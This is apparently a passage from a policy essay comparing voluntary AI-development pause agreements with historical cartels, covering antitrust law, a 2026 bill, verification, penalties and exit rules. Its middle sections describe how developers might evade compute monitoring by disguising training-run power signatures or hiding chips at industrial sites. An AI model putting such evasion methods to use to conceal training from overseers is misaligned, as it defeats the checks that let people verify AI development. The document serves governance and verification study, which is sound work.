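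The accusation that leading AI companies want to shut out competitors fits a voluntary pause less well, because developers that don't join can keep working and catch up. It is more plausible if the leading companies also ask for safety rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. Ferguson complained about this combination of requests.

Some lawyers think existing law already gives the companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) argues that state governments can authorise such cooperation without breaking federal antitrust law. American courts generally protect private companies from antitrust liability on this basis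 only if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition and actively supervises them. A state would therefore have to supervise the companies more closely than the July bill requires of the Justice Department.

If these lawyers are right, developers can begin sharing warnings and test results without waiting for Congress. But a court could still condemn a binding pause as a limit on output, and the Buist lawsuit suggests that customers may sue even before anyone has signed such an agreement.

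A binding statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress ordered every developer to stop when its models reached specified danger thresholds, a company that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. The law could also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pause. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the Buist case, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements", and his clients say they do not oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

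Congress would have to define the thresholds for a technology that changes within months, and then either get the president's signature or override his veto. An American statute also could not directly stop a developer in China. The international framework that the 1,200 employees asked for might, but only if other governments agreed to it.

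## What the historical cases imply for agreements among AI developers

The July 2026 bill would let AI developers promise one another to delay a model, but it assigns no one to check whether they keep the promise. The older cartels are a guide to such an arrangement only if a safety agreement is similar enough to a cartel.

### How far the comparison holds

Developers who sign a safety agreement face much the same temptation to cheat as cartel members. Cartel members cut output to raise their profits at their customers' expense, whereas the developers want to protect people outside the industry and may lose money by doing so. But if five of six developers stop training stronger models, the sixth still gains by continuing, because it will have the best product when the others resume. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with agreements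 between states, therefore judges an agreement's stability partly by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

Developers also have a reason to comply that steelmakers lacked. A developer that cheats raises the risk of a disaster that could harm the developer too, so an agreement should be more stable if it greatly reduces that risk. But each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors, as Felstead notes, and conclude that it should continue development.

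Punishing a cheat may be harder among AI developers than in a cartel. Cartel members can return to full competition and so reduce a cheat's later profits, but a developer that trains in secret for a year might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer hurt it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause between two rival countries. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs fewer months to pull ahead, and the other has less time to respond. The cotton mills did not have this problem, because idle spindles did not become more powerful. In the paper's main example, an agreement that both countries want to keep can last 18.9 months. It could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to agree at all. The problem is real, though these figures come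 from an invented scenario.

The small number of leading developers should make cheating easier to notice, as in the smaller Japanese recession cartels. But AI changes much faster than steel or cotton. The NRA took ten months to make one silk manufacturer comply. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than fivefold in that time.

### What an inspector could see

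The difficulty of checking an agreement depends on what it limits.

| What developers agree to limit | Closest older limit | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of new models | Published prices | Customers notice a new model at once |
| Large training runs | Steel tonnage, idle spindles | Electricity use, chip counts, computing records |
| Research, including AI's work on its successors | None | Access to the company's staff and internal systems |

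A promise to delay releases is easy to check, but it would not stop the race, because a company could keep training stronger models and using them internally.

AI training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips switch between heavy computation and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what a meter outside the operator's control would record. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight disguises they tested, one often worked for five minutes at a time, but over a day the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small tests, this disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing power.

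Such a meter would not depend on honest reporting. Japanese oil refiners left more than two thirds of their excess production out of their reports to MITI. But Kimpson and colleagues worked with simulated data, and some other kinds of computing produce the rhythm their method detects. The research is also very new. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

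The 87 percent figure comes with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to each site every day, 100 compliant data centres would together produce a false alarm about every ten days. In Green and Porter's model, cartel members start price wars even though no one has cheated. Developers could avoid a similar breakdown by responding to an alarm with an inspection instead of abandoning the agreement.

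Inspectors could also use computing records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators keep a register of the work their chips do, and that a data centre both sides trust repeat part of this work to confirm that it took place. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that detailed records would contain the developers' most valuable secrets, their models and algorithms.

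Records from known data centres also don't cover secret ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a cheat that hides small groups of chips at American industrial sites with heavy power use. If there are 1,000 suitable sites and the cheat uses 50 of them, inspectors who visit just under 60 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group of chips. If the cheat needs only 10 sites, inspectors have to visit about 260 for the same chance.

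Research is the hardest activity to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that running an existing model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor virtually all the relevant computing clusters to be confident that no one was using models for forbidden research.

This affects one of the first limits that a developer has adopted. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after its training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the delay far too short. The delay also cannot be checked with a power meter, though someone working inside the company could check it. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the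 same kind of access as employees. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

### How developers kept earlier promises

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their voluntary safety commitments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

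A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores therefore do not show that companies broke their promises. But the White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance, so the public could not tell which companies had kept their promises.

The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Taylor found a similar pattern in the NRA's records, where output fell more in industries with a trade association. In both cases the organisation may have improved compliance, or its members may have been more likely to comply anyway. The forum has published very few details of how its members share information (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), so outsiders can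 learn little about what it contributes.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what risks they considered intolerable and what they would do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

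Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, competition pushes the others to follow. The Knoxville grocer who gave up his Blue Eagle in 1933 described the same pressure.

The most recent commitments provide for more checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. The auditors report to each company's own board, so the other signatories do not learn from the audits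 whether that company is complying.

### Coordinated pausing

Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a failed safety test on one model would pause work on all similar models. A developer could cheat at each step by running easy tests, delaying the notification, claiming that its own model was not similar, or declaring the problem solved too early. The tests are the weakest point if developers run their own, because a developer that finds a danger has to pause its own work. The scheme could also tempt a developer that has fallen behind to fail a test on purpose, since this would pause the leaders' work too.

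The version with a single auditor would remove much of the opportunity to cheat. It would also protect trade secrets, because the auditor could see each company's results without showing them to competitors. Many Austrian cartels did something similar by letting a committee or lawyer ask for members' records. But the auditor would see only the models that developers submitted, so someone would still have to look for secret training runs.

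### Reports and inspectors

The July bill requires only one report, a notice to the Justice Department before a delay begins. As with the yearly statements of American export associations, officials would learn about the agreement but not whether members kept it. The American industry codes suggest that reporting figures regularly can help, but mainly where an organisation reads and acts on them.

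The U.S. Senate bill could even make monitoring harder. The department may use the notice only in connection with an injunction against the developers, so it could not pass the notice to an inspector. The clause on sharing information does not permit developers to exchange cost information, and a report on how many chips a company used for a training run would reveal much about its costs. Developers could argue that the separate clause on delays covers such reports, but the bill has no wording to that effect.

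The bill also does not name an inspector. In the American hat industry, a false set of payroll records was found only because the code authority had sent someone to the factory. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government test their models. But officials who test one model cannot tell whether the company is secretly training another.

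Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments sometimes place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

### What penalty would deter cheating

Suppose a developer would gain 500 by secretly continuing its work, and would lose 800 through fines and lost business if caught. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating is profitable on average when 800 times the chance of detection is less than 500. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 500/800, or 62.5 percent, to deter cheating.

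*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a formula in which a developer caught cheating also loses what it gained. Cheating is then worthwhile only if 800p is less than 500(1 − p), where p is the chance of detection, so a chance of 500/1,300, or 38.5 percent, is enough to deter it. But even if a government made the developer delete its new model, its researchers would remember what they had learned. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating therefore lies between 38.5 and 62.5 percent, and is closer to the higher figure if inspectors discover the cheating late.

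A developer that cheats will also do so where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors detect 87 percent of secret runs in known data centres but only 30 percent at hidden sites, it will use a hidden site. If it keeps its gain of 500 even when caught, the penalty must be at least 500/0.3, or about 1,667, to deter it.

The July bill contains no penalty for breaking a safety agreement. Under the bill, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a delay, but cannot punish a developer for secretly ending one. Developers could write penalties into a contract, as Austrian cartels did, but those cartels could rely on courts to enforce their contracts. The bill removes the antitrust objection to an agreement but leaves open whether a court must enforce it.

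Bad publicity would probably be a weak substitute. The Blue Eagle worked for a few months because some customers avoided firms that had lost it. A developer that breaks a pause may have the best model on the market, so its customers would have to accept a worse product to punish it.

### How to allot limits

The bill calls for developers to describe the scope of a restriction, but it does not regulate how they divide the restriction among themselves. If each developer could use only as much computing power as it did last year, a company that had just opened a large data centre would object for the same reason Sumitomo Metals did in 1965. Limits based on capacity would give every developer a reason to buy more chips before the next agreement.

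A rule that applies equally to every developer avoids bargaining over shares, and the waiting period that Anthropic adopted could be such a rule. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Common rules can still favour some companies. If all developers had to stop at their present level, the leader would keep its lead, whereas a ban only on models above a certain level would let the others catch up. Developers would therefore disagree about the rule even if they all wanted to slow down. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one has yet worked out what such a slowdown would mean in practice.

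### Outsiders

In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, new competitors ended more private cartels than cheating did. The American codes and Germany's compulsory cartels dealt with this threat by binding outsiders too. The July bill cannot bind outsiders because it only protects developers that choose to cooperate.

However, AI developers outside a pause agreement may gain less from it than firms outside a cartel do. When a steel cartel cuts production, an outsider can sell more steel at a higher price. An AI outsider can also win customers, but it may depend on the leaders for ideas. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to copy or steal. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from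 the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

This would buy time, but perhaps not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

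Open-weight models would also limit what an agreement could do, because anyone can download and run them and their developers cannot recall the copies. An agreement could delay the next open-weight model if its developer joined, but it could not stop people from modifying the current ones.

### Control, exit and expiry

The bill creates no body to run an agreement, so the developers would decide who interprets it. The American steel code gave companies votes in proportion to their sales and let the industry's directors investigate competitors' prices. If AI developers copied this, the largest could decide which models were dangerous and learn a smaller rival's plans. Smaller companies already worry about decisions made without them, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that they were unhappy with the government's secrecy about its rules for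 frontier models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The timing is a good reason to have people outside the companies set the thresholds, though it does not prove bad faith.

The bill also has no rules for leaving. If members can quit overnight, the first to leave gets a head start, but if they cannot quit at all, they remain bound even if an outsider catches up. German cartel members could leave without notice for a weighty reason, and the Cartel Court heard many disputes over what counted as one. Austrian cartels could require up to six months' notice. AI developers would probably need a much shorter notice period, during which the departing company would remain open to inspection while the others prepared to resume.

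The bill also sets no end date. Japanese recession cartels had to seek renewal every few months. Most got at least one renewal, so a time limit does not guarantee that an agreement ends on schedule, but it does make the members justify the agreement again. A similar rule for AI could require developers to submit new test results and evidence of compliance before each renewal.

### Are cartels the wrong precedent?

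Much of the research on verifying AI agreements draws on arms control instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests that future agreements may resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or START, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Gan also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements were meant to prevent harm, as a pause in AI development would be. A cartel exists to make money, so its members have little reason to comply when cheating is more profitable.

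Treaties are the better precedent for a pause between the United States and China, since no court can fine either government. But the July bill deals with private companies in one country. Like the steelmakers and cotton mills, these companies compete for the same customers, can make contracts, and answer to a government that could inspect and fine them.

Computing power also resembles ordinary industrial capacity more than it resembles nuclear material. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that computing power has far more civilian uses than nuclear material does. Finding undeclared bomb material is enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds a hall full of chips still has to learn what they are doing, much as an official in a Japanese cotton mill had to learn which spindles were running.

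A public purpose does not guarantee compliance either. The American codes were supposed to end the Depression, and many firms joined out of patriotism or fear of a boycott. They stopped complying when they saw others cheat without punishment.

The comparison with cartels is misleading in one respect, because cheating in a cartel usually benefits customers, so lax enforcement often helped the public. If a developer secretly broke a safety agreement, the public would face the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce, and might be less prepared because everyone believed development had stopped.
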